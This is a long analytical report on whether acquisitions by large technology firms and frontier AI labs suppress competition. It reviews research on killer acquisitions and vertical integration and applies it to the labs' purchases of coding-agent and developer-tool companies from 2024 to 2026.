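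The study identified each app's rivals from Google's list of similar apps at the time of the purchase. It compared the rivals of apps that a big firm had already bought with the rivals of apps it would buy later. After a purchase, a rival's chance of issuing an update in a given quarter fell by 2.8 percentage points. Updates that added features also became less common, and the affected developers moved some of their effort to their other apps. Prices did not change. Updates are a rough measure of innovation, since many only fix bugs. Still, the study shows that a purchase can reduce competition even when the buyer keeps the product, because other developers may put in less effort.

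*Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from European Merger Cases* (Ivaldi, Petit and Ünekbaş, 2024) reported more reassuring results. It examined nine technology deals reviewed by the European Commission, including Microsoft's purchases of Skype and LinkedIn and Google's purchase of Fitbit, and found that none had been followed by the loss of the target's products, weaker competitors or a drop in entry and innovation. Because outsiders cannot see what a merged firm does with a product, the researchers read its competitors' annual reports. They checked whether competitors had stopped naming the acquired business as a rival, whether competitors' sales had weakened, and whether new firms and products had stopped appearing. They argue that a harmful killer acquisition should produce all three changes.

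Nine deals are too few to establish a rate, and these nine are unusual because the Commission mostly reviews large deals involving established products, whereas the suspicious drug deals were small enough to escape notification. The results also depend on the length of the follow-up. Microsoft closed Skype in 2025, but it had owned the service for 14 years, and few people would say it bought Skype to kill a rival.

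### When AI products close

The most recent count, *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025), covers 56 AI companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. Seven of the products still had their own brand and website, and three had moved to the buyer's website. The other 46, or 82%, were gone. The comparable figure for the same five buyers across all industries was 61% of 327 purchases.

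The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the fate of 9% of the products in the all-industry group was unknown, while the AI group had no unknown cases. Excluding those products raises the all-industry figure to 67%. Bottan and Gautier suggest that buyers of AI companies care more about the underlying technology than about the product, or that AI start-ups fail more often.

These purchases also predate today's coding agents. The five firms have since bought far fewer start-ups, which Bottan and Gautier define as companies no more than three years old with at most 50 staff. The firms bought 62 from 2015 to 2017 but only five from 2022 to July 2025. Some of this decline may reflect a shift to acquihires, which might not appear in a list of acquisitions.

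### A closed product is not always a suppressed technology

A product can disappear while its technology stays in use under another name. Amazon bought Elemental Technologies, which makes video-processing software, in 2015 and later renamed it AWS Elemental. Gautier and Lamesch list it as discontinued because the original brand was gone. Bottan and Gautier cite it as an example of a product the buyer has integrated and still offers. Both classifications are accurate under their own definitions, but only the second shows whether customers can still buy the software.

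Counts of missing websites have the same weakness. *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, found that 67% of 191 acquired companies no longer had their own website. Some sites had closed, and others redirected visitors to the buyer. SOMO cautions that the figure does not mean the buyers killed two-thirds of the companies.

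To show that a buyer suppressed a technology, a researcher would need evidence that the product closed, that its main functions did not reappear in the buyer's products, and that the work was promising enough for someone else to have continued it. The drug study comes close to meeting this standard, but none of the software studies does. Even when a buyer has suppressed a technology, the harm depends on what customers do next. If a lab closed a coding agent and most of the agent's users moved to another independent company, competition might hardly suffer.

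### Whether the staff stay

Buyers often defend closing a product by saying they wanted the team, which is more convincing if the team stays. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2018) used US census records that link workers to employers to compare people who joined a company through the purchase of their start-up with the company's ordinary hires. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most of a start-up's staff have no say in its sale. Acquired workers who had preferred start-up work were the most likely to leave, and leavers were more likely to found companies. Gautier and Lamesch cite Kim and work by Ng and Stuart as reason to doubt that buying a company is always an effective way to recruit.

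High turnover among the acquired engineers weakens the claim that they carry on a closed product's work at the buyer. It also limits how much the buyer can suppress, because people who leave can build something similar elsewhere. These departures matter more in software than in drugs, where the company keeps the patent after the inventor leaves.

Kim's figures probably overstate how often people leave after AI acquihires, because the buyer in those deals usually negotiates with a small group of founders and engineers who have a say in the deal and often have a financial reason to stay. Bottan and Gautier point to theoretical work by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke in which a firm may acquire talent partly to keep it from competitors. A lab that retains people a rival needs could therefore weaken that rival without shelving any project.

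### Whether buyouts deter new start-ups

In *The Economic Impact of the DMA*, a talk on the EU's Digital Markets Act, Affeldt (2024) says that the hope of a buyout encourages start-ups, but that purchases by large technology firms also make a market more concentrated, which can discourage newcomers.

In 2020, Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales made the best-known case that acquisitions deter newcomers. In their model, customers who find it difficult to switch products hesitate to try a newcomer if they expect a dominant platform to buy it and offer its features anyway. The newcomer then gains fewer early users and is worth less, even to the platform. Investors therefore avoid start-ups whose products are close to the platform's, an area venture capitalists call the kill zone. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell after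 major purchases by Facebook and Google. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a first attempt to measure the effect, but they also cite the economist Luís Cabral's warning that stricter merger rules could discourage innovation considerably.

Later studies do not agree on which effect is stronger. Affeldt and Kesler found that developers launched fewer new apps in markets where a big technology firm had made a purchase. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022) found that venture funding rose briefly after such purchases. Luise Eisfeld (2023) estimated a model of the business software market in which banning all start-up acquisitions would noticeably reduce the number of new companies. The studies cover different markets and measure different things, so each finding may be right for the market it covers.

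Buyouts can also affect what founders choose to build. In another of Cabral's models, which Gautier and Lamesch describe, the prospect of a sale encourages small improvements to a dominant firm's product and discourages attempts to replace it. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar concern that the hope of a buyout may lead drug start-ups to copy existing treatments.

The kill zone argument looks weaker for AI agents than it did for social networks. A coding agent edits files that stay with the developer, who can try a new agent without persuading friends or colleagues to switch too. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also gives investors a reason to fund other agent companies. Cabral's concern about direction seems more relevant, because a founder who hopes to sell to a lab has good reason to build something that fits the lab's existing agent.

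### How far this applies to AI agents

The drug study would be hard to repeat with AI agents. No public database tracks an agent's development regardless of who owns it. The drug study also relied on buyers with no competing product for comparison, but the leading labs all sell coding agents, so almost any coding-agent company they bought would compete with a product they already sell. Purchases of companies that make testing tools or experiment trackers might provide some comparison, though these products differ from agents in other ways.

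An agent company's work would be harder to trace after a sale than a drug, which keeps its chemical identity when it changes hands and has patents that show who owns what. The work might be a better way to search a large body of code or to shorten a long conversation. The buyer can rewrite such a feature into its own harness within weeks, and other companies can develop the same idea independently. If a similar feature then appeared in the lab's product, it would be hard to tell whether it came from the acquired company. Cunningham and colleagues note that weaker patent protection, the importance of staff and the lack of data would make their method harder to apply to technology firms.

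The estimate of 5.3% to 7.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often labs will buy agent companies to shut them down. The conditions behind it are more useful. One of them, weak competition, is usually absent for coding agents, whose makers face several competitors. Deliberate suppression is therefore probably rare, although no study has measured its rate.

Closures of acquired products will probably be much more common. In the software studies, buyers closed between half and four-fifths of what they bought, and small products and those from young companies were closed most often. A small AI tool is therefore unlikely to last long under its own name, while a large agent with many paying users is more likely to. However, a product can lose its name and stay in use. Cursor is now called Grok Build, so a test that requires the original brand to survive could count it as discontinued, even though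 developers went on using it.

Closing an acquired project can reduce outside scrutiny even if no technology is lost. A lab could move an acquired agent into its private research tools and withdraw the public version. The lab's engineers would still have the technology, but customers and independent researchers could no longer test it.

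## Studies of vertical integration in other industries

Economists have studied what happens when firms in industries from cement to cable television buy their customers or suppliers. Two surveys of this work differ on how much harm to expect.

### Two readings of the evidence

Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, found that most decisions to integrate benefited both consumers and the firms. This seemed to hold even in many highly concentrated industries. The strength of the evidence surprised them, and they concluded that a competition authority should have to show that a vertical arrangement is harmful before acting against it.

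Beck and Scott Morton (2020), in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers*, re-examined the underlying studies and found much less evidence in them. They started with 31 studies of how integration affected prices, profits and similar outcomes, most of them from the 2007 survey. Two had no statistical analysis. Six relied on stock-market data, which is hard to interpret because a rival's share price may fall whether the merged firm has become more efficient or has started to cut the rival off. Four concerned laws that kept producers out of retailing. Eight compared integrated firms with separate ones at a single point in time, although firms that choose to integrate may differ in other ways. The last 11 followed firms over time, but Beck and Scott Morton thought seven of these had no clear implications for consumers. Of the remaining four, three found benefits and one found harm.

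They also reviewed 17 newer studies: 11 had some evidence of harm and nine had some evidence of benefits (a few had both). In the published version of the article, Beck and Scott Morton (2021) call the evidence "decidedly mixed" and reject any presumption that most vertical mergers are harmless. They add that researchers can study only the mergers that firms attempted and authorities allowed. If enforcement deters the worst deals, the ones that go ahead will look fairly benign, and a study of them will underestimate the harm that laxer rules would permit.

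In *Presumptions in Vertical Mergers*, Lafontaine and Slade (2021) accept several of these limits. Their earlier survey was mostly about why firms integrate, and many of the studies it covered were of reasonably competitive industries. Often the firms already dealt only with each other, so a merger could not have shut out anyone new. Only two studies weighed foreclosure against efficiency gains, and both found the gains were larger.

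The 2021 paper reviews 12 studies of what followed particular mergers or break-ups in industries that might concern a competition authority. It classifies vertical integration as good for consumers in four studies, bad in one and roughly neutral in seven. Excluding the three studies based on share prices and the two on forced break-ups leaves none good, one bad and six neutral.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an authority should assume before it examines a deal. Lafontaine and Slade still think efficiency outweighs harm in most settings, but they no longer see enough evidence for a legal presumption about strictly vertical mergers. Beck and Scott Morton agree that many such mergers do no harm. An average over petrol stations, hospitals and breweries would poorly predict what AI labs will do. The individual studies are more useful because some show when a merged firm treated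 its rivals badly.

### Cable companies that owned sports channels

*The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured both the benefits and the harms of integration in US television. Cable companies own many of the regional sports channels that show local teams' games. A cable company that owns such a channel can offer it to subscribers more cheaply, but it can also withhold the games from the two competing satellite companies.

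The researchers gathered prices, channel line-ups, subscriptions and viewing figures for 2000 to 2010, covering an average of 39.7 million households a year. They used the data to estimate a structural model, a set of equations for how households choose what to watch and which company to subscribe to, and how companies set prices and bargain over fees. The model let them recalculate prices and subscriptions under different ownership.

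A gap in federal rules made foreclosure easier to measure. The rules required cable companies to offer their channels to competitors on fair terms, but only if the channels reached distributors by satellite. In Philadelphia and San Diego, cable companies that owned sports channels transmitted them over land and did not supply them to satellite TV companies.

Crawford and colleagues then simulated a merger between a distributor and each of 26 sports channels. With the access rules in force, the average merger lowered cable prices by 1.2%, or $0.67 a month per subscriber. Without the rules, the merged firm refused to supply its rivals in four of the 26 cases, and in the other 22 the rivals paid 18% higher fees on average. Even then, consumers gained just under $0.40 per household per month from the average merger. In the four cases where the merged firm refused, the gain was too small to distinguish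 from zero. It tended to refuse where the cable company could serve more than about 85% of the households in the channel's region.

The study also tested how far merged firms act as a single firm. When cable companies set prices and chose channels, they behaved as if each dollar of their sports channel's profit were worth only $0.79 to them. The sports channels, by contrast, took full account of what their parent gained when a rival lost access. The textbook argument about double margins assumes that a merged firm counts all of its profit when it sets prices, so the $0.79 estimate is a reason to be careful with that argument.

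The average gain comes from a simulation and depends on a low estimate of how strongly channels favour their owners. Crawford and colleagues note that more foreclosure would make the mergers less beneficial. They also leave out investment, so the result excludes any harm from satellite companies earning less and becoming weaker competitors. The evidence on fees from an actual deal is similar. According to Beck and Scott Morton, the Federal Communications Commission found that fees for News Corp's channels rose faster after News Corp became linked by ownership to the satellite company DirecTV. The Commission did not measure any offsetting benefits.

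### Bottlers that also sold a rival's drinks

The soft drink industry is a closer parallel to an agent that offers several labs' models. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate, and bottlers turn it into drinks and sell them to shops at prices they set. Some of these bottlers also handled Dr Pepper and other brands of a third company, Dr Pepper Snapple Group. In 2009 and 2010, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought bottlers that accounted for about three-quarters of their sales of bottled and canned soft drinks.

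The purchases removed one of the two markups on Coke and Pepsi but left both on Dr Pepper. Suppose a bottler earns 10 cents on each bottle of Coke or Dr Pepper. After Coca-Cola buys the bottler, the merged firm earns 30 cents on a bottle of Coke, because it also collects the profit on the concentrate, but still earns 10 cents on Dr Pepper. If a slightly higher price for Dr Pepper leads a shopper to choose Coke, the merged firm gains 20 cents, whereas the independent bottler would have gained nothing. Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, call this the Edgeworth-Salinger effect, after two economists who worked on the theory.

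To test this, Luco and Marshall used weekly shop prices from 50 metropolitan areas from 2007 to 2012. Because Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought only some of their bottlers, the researchers could compare the price of the same drink in places where its bottler had been bought and places where it had not. They also compared different drinks in the same shop. Dr Pepper Snapple brands from the acquired bottlers became 1.2% to 1.5% more expensive. Coke and Pepsi brands became 0.8% to 1.2% cheaper, although some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. The average price across all soft drinks did not change significantly.

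This design gives better evidence of cause than comparing integrated and separate firms at one point in time, because prices in the two sets of places had moved together before the deals. It measures the effect on prices over about two years, but not whether shoppers as a group were better or worse off, which depends on how much they liked each brand.

Cursor is in much the same position as the acquired bottlers, because it offers OpenAI's models alongside those of its owner, SpaceX. SpaceX probably earns more when a user chooses one of its own models. It could encourage that choice without dropping OpenAI's models, by charging more for them, counting them more heavily against a user's monthly allowance or making its own model the default. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo also signed new licences to keep selling their rival's products. Cursor could therefore still offer OpenAI's models without treating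 them equally.

### Supply links that break after a merger

A study of one industry can measure prices well, but its findings may not apply elsewhere. *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure* (Boehm and Sonntag, 2023) instead used records of which firms supplied which others across many industries and countries. Companies were more likely to stop buying from a supplier after it merged with one of their competitors than after it merged with an unrelated firm.

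A broken link could also cause a merger, since a supplier that has lost one customer might merge with another. To test for this, Boehm and Sonntag looked at mergers that followed a fall in the supplier's share price for reasons unrelated to its business, such as sales by mutual funds that needed cash, and found the same pattern. They did not find it for deals that the firms had discussed or announced but never completed. Both results suggest that the mergers caused the breaks.

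The affected companies also lost substantial sales, but less if they already had other suppliers. The records do not show who ended a relationship. The supplier may have refused to continue or raised its price, or the customer may have left to avoid depending on a competitor. The data also do not include prices or quality, so the study cannot show whether consumers were harmed.

Agent companies face the same choice when a lab buys one of their competitors. Some might move work to another lab's models before the first lab has treated them badly, especially if they think it could learn from their traffic. If a lab sold less to other agent companies after an acquisition, that alone would therefore be weak evidence of foreclosure.

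### Factories that ship little to their owners

The theory of double margins assumes that the merged firm uses its own input, which is often not true in American manufacturing. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, examined shipments from plants whose owners also had plants that could use their products. About half of the supplying plants reported no shipments to those other plants. Slade (2020), in *Vertical Mergers*, puts the median share of shipments that stayed inside the firm at 0.4%, or 0.1% by value, though she notes that a broad definition of vertical integration partly explains this figure.

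Atalay and colleagues suggest that firms own production chains mainly to share intangible inputs, such as management skills and know-how. As evidence, they found that plants came to resemble their new owner's plants after a sale. Beck and Scott Morton are more cautious about this explanation because most differences between integrated and other plants existed before integration, and firm size accounts for much of the rest. Shipment records can rule out the movement of goods as the usual reason for ownership, but they cannot show directly that knowledge moved instead.

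For an AI lab, the equivalent of a shipment is a request from the acquired agent to the lab's own model. If most requests still go to other labs, the purchase removes few double margins, and the lab has little reason to pass a saving on to users. But the lab may still gain the engineers' knowledge or records of how programmers work. Outsiders rarely know what share of requests the agent sends to the buyer's models before and after the sale, so they usually can't tell which explanation fits a deal.

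### When the platform's owner enters the market

Labs can compete with their customers without buying them, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Studies of online platforms are a better guide to this than studies of mergers. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu (2018) tracked products that independent sellers offered on Amazon to see which ones Amazon later sold itself. Amazon was more likely to start selling products that were already successful, and less likely to start selling those that took sellers a lot of effort to grow. Affected sellers became less inclined to expand on the site, but buyers paid less for shipping and demand for the products rose.

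Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) found that when Google looked likely to enter their market, Android developers updated the threatened apps less and raised their prices, even before Google had released a competing app. The developers put more effort into new apps and into existing ones that Google did not threaten. Affeldt and Kesler found a similar shift of effort after large technology firms bought apps, so buying an app may discourage rivals in much the same way as building one.

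These studies compare affected products with similar unaffected ones, but a platform owner chooses which product markets to enter. Amazon may pick products whose sales would have grown anyway, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its entry from the reason for it. The findings also do not establish that Amazon used private sales data, because its public rankings already show which products sell well.

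Frontier labs already compete in the agent market. An agent company that competes with Claude Code therefore has reason to avoid features that Anthropic might soon add, whether or not Anthropic ever buys another agent company. An acquisition might strengthen that reason, but a study that attributed the whole effect to it would overstate the acquisition's harm.

### What a price cannot show

Lower prices after a merger do not necessarily benefit customers, because the product may also get worse. Lafontaine and Slade describe a study by Ayako Suzuki, who found that after Time Warner merged with Turner Broadcasting in 1996, its cable prices fell but its subscriptions did not rise. Time Warner had replaced some rival channels with Turner's, and customers apparently preferred the old selection. The authorities had attached conditions to the merger to protect rival channels, so the case does not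 show what Time Warner would have done without those conditions.

Researchers can sometimes estimate quality from what people buy, but only if they can separate its effect from everything else that affects demand. Beck and Scott Morton criticize a study of video games by Ricard Gil and Frederic Warzynski on this point. Integrated publishers' games sold more, and the study attributed to higher quality the extra sales that release dates and marketing did not explain. Other differences between the games could have produced the same result. The spacing of release dates had a slightly larger effect than the study's estimate for quality, and this spacing may simply have reduced competition.

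Access to information is even harder to study through prices. When the Federal Trade Commission allowed the bottler deals, it set conditions on how the merged companies managed information. The shop price of Dr Pepper would not reveal whether Coca-Cola had learned something useful about Dr Pepper's plans. Prices also don't show whether outsiders can inspect a product. Suppose a lab bought a coding agent, cut its price by 10% and stopped giving customers logs of the agent's actions. A price study would count the lower price as a benefit, even though a bank using the agent could no longer check how it had handled the bank's code.

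### How well the findings fit AI agents

The best-supported lesson for AI is that a merged firm often keeps supplying its rivals but on worse terms. This happened in 22 of the 26 television simulations, and the higher Dr Pepper prices are a milder effect of the same incentive. The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI, because the 18% increase in television fees depends on how much viewers want local sports, and the 85% threshold for refusal depends on the territories of cable companies.

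Labs should be less likely to refuse to supply their AI models because agent companies can usually switch labs, whereas a satellite company could not replace the local baseball team's games with another city's. Boehm and Sonntag's finding that other suppliers reduce the damage probably applies here too, though less to an agent company that needs one lab's strongest model for work that other models cannot do.

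AI products also change much faster than soft drinks. A can of Dr Pepper was the same product in 2007 and 2012, so Luco and Marshall could compare its price over time. A million tokens bought in two different years may provide very different capabilities. Agents usually reach every region at once, so researchers would lack the unaffected territories they could use for comparison with bottlers. An agent company could also lose customers because of even a short delay in access to a new model, without any change in price. Slade cites William Rogerson's work on a similar risk in a proposed merger of Comcast and Time Warner, which Rogerson thought would have harmed online video services just as they were becoming serious competitors.

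The television and soft-drink studies have no close equivalent to the labs' view of how customers use their models. A concentrate maker learns how much a bottler orders, while a lab receives the prompts an agent sends, even if a contract prevents the lab from storing them. Amazon's view of its sellers is closer, though it covers their sales rather than the work itself. Labs receive the prompts before any merger, so an acquisition does not create this information advantage.

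A lab could have a reason to stop supplying an agent company after a competitor buys it. Cursor's servers assemble the prompts that its users send to OpenAI's models, so SpaceX now owns a company that handles a competitor's traffic. Depending on the contracts and the users' privacy settings, SpaceX might learn where OpenAI's models succeed or fail on real programming work. Boehm and Sonntag studied the opposite case, in which the supplier merges and one of its other customers loses access.

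## Agent and tool companies bought by AI labs since 2024

From June 2024 to November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX bought or agreed to buy at least 13 companies that made AI agents or tools for building software. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is by far the largest of these deals and not very typical. Only five of the 13 made agents or software for running them, and at least three of the other eight already supplied the lab that bought them. A lab that buys a supplier can keep the tool for its own engineers and stop selling it to everyone else, as OpenAI has done.

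### Thirteen purchases

The table covers deals in which a frontier lab, or the lab's owner, bought or agreed to buy a whole company between January 2024 and early December 2026. The company's main product had to be an AI agent or a tool that developers use to build, test or run software, including AI systems. Each date is when the deal was announced, except Cursor's, which is the month the sale closed.

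| Date | Buyer | Company and product | Price, if known | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Rockset, a database for search and analytics | – | Closed to outside customers |
| Sept 2025 | OpenAI | Statsig, tools for testing changes to a product | $1.1 billion | Still serving its customers in Dec 2025 |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Software Applications, maker of Sky, an agent for Mac computers | – | Not yet released when sold |
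| Dec 2025 | Anthropic | Bun, software that runs JavaScript programs | – | Open source |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Neptune, an experiment tracker | Reportedly under $400 million, in stock | Closed to outside customers |
| Dec 2025 | Meta | Manus, a general-purpose agent | $2 billion | Purchase undone |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo, security tests for AI systems | – | Due to become part of OpenAI's business platform |
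| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Astral, tools for Python programmers | – | Open source |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Stainless, developer tools | – | Unclear |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Ona, cloud environments for coding agents | – | Still sold when the deal was announced |
| Aug 2026 | SpaceX | Cursor, a coding agent | $60 billion | Still sold, as Grok Build |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Pierre, code storage and interface libraries | – | Still sold, with the libraries open source |
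| Nov 2026 | Meta | Conductor, an app for running several coding agents at once | – | Ended, and staff moved to Meta |

The table is incomplete. Crunchbase, a database of start-up deals, counted 17 purchases by OpenAI from 2023 to March 2026, and only six of them are in the table. Some of the others had nothing to do with software development, such as Torch, a health-care technology company that OpenAI bought for around $60 million (Quartz, 2026). The table may be even less complete for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic had made at least four smaller acquisitions in 2026 by the middle of August, and the table has one.

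Decart is not in the table because Dina described talks that could still fail. The company's software gets more work out of the same chips, which lowers the cost of training and running models. Decart did not need rescuing, since investors had valued it at about $4 billion in May, when it raised $300 million.

A few other deals are borderline. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October 2026, but Opaque's technology protects sensitive data while AI systems use it, which makes it closer to a security product than a development tool (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Ode, a venture Anthropic set up with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, has bought two consultancies that help companies adopt AI. One of them, Fractional AI, ended an eleven-month partnership with OpenAI when its sale closed (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy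 Casper Studios*). Ode still uses other labs' models where they fit a job better.

The most important gap is acquihires. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, an agent start-up, in 2024. The next year Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a coding-agent company, and Anthropic hired the team behind Humanloop, which made tools for testing AI applications. Small deals of this kind are easy to miss, and the products involved are the least likely to survive.

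### What became of the products

Nine of the 13 purchases fall into four groups by what happened to the product. Statsig, Ona, Cursor and Pierre's Code Storage still served customers as of the latest reports. Bun and Astral's tools remain open source, so anyone may read, use and change their code. OpenAI closed Rockset and Neptune to outside customers and kept the technology. Meta is shutting down Conductor and has taken on its staff.

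The other four deals don't fit any group. The American Bazaar noted that Sky's maker had not released it by the time of the sale, so it had no public users to lose. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for business agents, leaving the future of the separate product unclear. The Information (2026) reported the purchase of Stainless but not what would happen to its tools. Meta's purchase of Manus failed after China blocked it, and DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site, carried a report that Meta had separated its operations from Manus's and stopped sharing data with it.

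The evidence that the six products have survived is stronger for some than for others. Bun released a large public update seven months after its sale, and Cursor's editor is still on the market. Ona promised to support its customers under existing commitments until its sale closed, but did not say what would happen to the separate product afterwards. For Statsig, TechRound's *Which startups have OpenAI acquired so far* (2025) confirms only that the company was still working with existing customers three months after the deal. For Astral and Pierre, the evidence is mostly a promise. OpenAI has said that Pierre's customers can keep using Code Storage after the sale closes, while it works to bring the service's features into Codex. That wording would allow OpenAI to close the separate service later.

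The labs' closure rate, three out of nine, is lower than in the studies of large technology firms, which closed between half and four-fifths of what they bought. But those firms had more time to close products. Gautier and Lamesch checked products at least 20 months after their purchase, and the only purchase in the table that old is Rockset, which closed. If Sky, Promptfoo and Stainless have all ended as separate products, the labs have closed six of 12, excluding Manus. So the labs may eventually close at least as large a share of acquired products as Google or Microsoft did.

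### Closures that removed a competitor

Meta bought Conductor, an app that competed with Muse Code, the coding agent Meta had launched three months earlier. Conductor let a programmer run several coding agents at once, each in its own copy of a project. According to *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026), Conductor stopped taking new users on November 4 and shut its hosted service on November 20, after which it would start deleting users' data. The desktop app will get new models and critical fixes until early 2027.

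Conductor had a harness of sorts but relied on agents from labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Without it, users can still run Claude Code and Codex directly, but they lose a place to use both side by side that no AI lab owned. Conductor's chief executive, Charlie Holtz, has said the team will have "something new" for users early next year. If that product does what Conductor did, Meta will have moved the project rather than suppressed it, though the new product may favour Meta's models.

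Neptune made an experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of each attempt to train a model so that researchers can compare them. OpenAI had no competing product to protect. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI had used Neptune's tools for more than a year and planned to keep them for itself while winding down other customers' access.

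The closure still left buyers of experiment trackers with one fewer seller. Neptune's other customers, some of whom may train models that compete with OpenAI's, also lost a working tool. OpenAI ended these relationships, whereas it was unclear who had ended the broken supply links that Boehm and Sonntag studied. The damage is probably modest, because other experiment trackers exist, such as Weights & Biases, and switching mainly takes time.

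OpenAI wanted Rockset's database to "power our retrieval infrastructure across products", Peters reports in *OpenAI's first acquisition is an enterprise data startup*. Retrieval here means finding the documents a model needs to answer a question. The acquisition took only a product off the market. Rockset's customers had to find another database, but OpenAI did not sell databases, so it gained nothing from customers having fewer choices.

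Closures are a poor measure of lost competition, because a competitor can lose its independence while its product stays on sale. Ona is an example. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer's own cloud* traces it back to Gitpod, a German company that moved programmers' work from their laptops to the cloud. Gitpod changed its name in late 2025 and rebuilt itself around AI agents. By 2026 customers were running Ona's agents on production work, so it competed with Codex to some extent. Labs with their own coding agents have therefore bought at least three competitors (Ona, Cursor and Conductor), and only Conductor has announced an end to its product.

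### Tools that are hard to take back

The labs made their firmest commitments about open-source tools. Anthropic promised that Bun would keep its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. If Anthropic stopped working on Bun, other programmers could continue developing the last public version. Astral, whose tools are downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month, expected OpenAI to keep supporting them as open source.

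Anthropic also has a selfish reason to look after Bun. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code's $1B ARR* explains that Claude Code ships as a Bun program, so a fault in Bun can easily become a fault in Anthropic's most important coding product. Claude Code adopted Bun in July 2025, five months before the purchase (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*).

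Bun has since had resources that an independent project might have struggled to find. In July 2026, Willison described a rewrite of Bun by teams of AI agents that would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Bun's developers did not have to pay because they work at Anthropic. This is close to the situation Fumagalli and colleagues describe, in which the buyer supplies something the start-up lacks, although a start-up with investors could afford $165,000.

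A hosted service gives its users much less protection, because it stops when the owner turns off the servers. Lovable, an AI start-up, is exposed to both kinds of purchase. It uses Bun and is a customer of Pierre's Code Storage, which cut the time it takes to fetch code by about 70%, according to *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic could not easily take Bun away from Lovable, but OpenAI could close Code Storage with a few months' notice.

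Making a tool open source doesn't determine who controls its development. OpenAI plans to explore ways for Astral's tools to work more closely with Codex. Other agents could use the same tools, but OpenAI's engineers would know about changes earlier and could choose which problems to fix first. There is no sign yet that either lab has used such control against a competitor.

### The reasons the buyers gave

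Most of the announcements describe the purchase as a way to improve the lab's own coding agent. Anthropic expected Bun to make Claude Code faster and more stable. OpenAI wanted Astral's tools so that Codex could help plan, check and maintain software as well as write it. OpenAI said it wanted Ona because Codex's most valuable jobs now lasted hours or days and needed somewhere to run after the user closed the laptop. Ona's software lets an agent work inside a customer's own cloud, where the customer controls what the agent can reach and how its activity is logged.

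Neptune is the only one of these companies that OpenAI said it bought mainly to help its own research. OpenAI (2025) described working with Neptune on tools to compare thousands of training runs, examine measurements from different layers of a model and find problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, planned to build them "deep into our training stack". This is the clearest case in the table of AI R&D tools moving inside a lab, and Neptune's product is one of the two that OpenAI closed to outsiders.

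The Pierre deal falls in between. Programmers use Git to track code changes. Each set of changes sits on its own branch, which the programmer pushes to a shared server and later merges into the main version. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had seen "in our own engineering work" how the systems around Git have to change as more work happens in parallel.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a long account of that work. Demand on its main code repository had grown so fast over the past year that OpenAI replaced the server software with its own system, Pando. *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, explains that demand grew because Codex lets one engineer have several changes waiting for tests at once, and each change brings more pushes, merges and downloads.

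To cope, Pando keeps each branch consistent on its own but doesn't guarantee a single consistent view of the whole repository at any moment. When someone downloads code, it sends the bundles of data it received earlier instead of assembling a new one for each request. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) reports that a typical push takes nearly 80% less time. Pando sends out about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a day.

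One engineer designed Pando, OpenAI's in-house system, and a team of agents wrote it. It went from design to live use in ten weeks. OpenAI's staff have used it since April 2026, but OpenAI has not released it. Anthropic also has an in-house system, Scion, which replaces Git altogether.

So OpenAI could have built code storage without buying Pierre. Pierre had a service with paying outside customers, and a small team that had made the file browser and the display of code changes in the Codex app. Deutscher notes that observers saw the deal as a challenge to GitHub, Microsoft's popular site for storing code. If they are right, the purchase could give programmers more choice, at least for a while.

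If, as Pando suggests, one engineer and some agents can build a private replacement for a major development tool in ten weeks, a ban on such purchases would not stop labs from getting private tools, though it might delay them a little. A ban would, however, have let Neptune's other customers keep using its product.

### Buyers that are not labs

Companies other than AI labs are also buying agent and tool makers. Cursor bought Graphite, which makes code review tools, and Firetiger. Graphite then came under a lab's ownership when SpaceX bought Cursor. A forecast of how many companies will stay independent therefore has to allow for labs acquiring some of them indirectly, by buying their parent companies.

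In November 2026 Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, bought Anon. Anon's founder, Mason (2026), explains in *Sierra acquires Anon* that the company's software lets agents use websites built for people, including signing in and filling out forms. Anon had offered the software as a kit that developers could build into their own products. The purchase brings the technology to Sierra's agents, and Sierra would have much the same reason as a lab to keep it from competitors.

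Stripe, a payments company, has bought OpenRouter, according to a headline in The Information. OpenRouter passes requests to models from many labs. Stripe has no frontier model to favour, which matters because software like OpenRouter makes it easier for customers to leave a lab that offers poor service.

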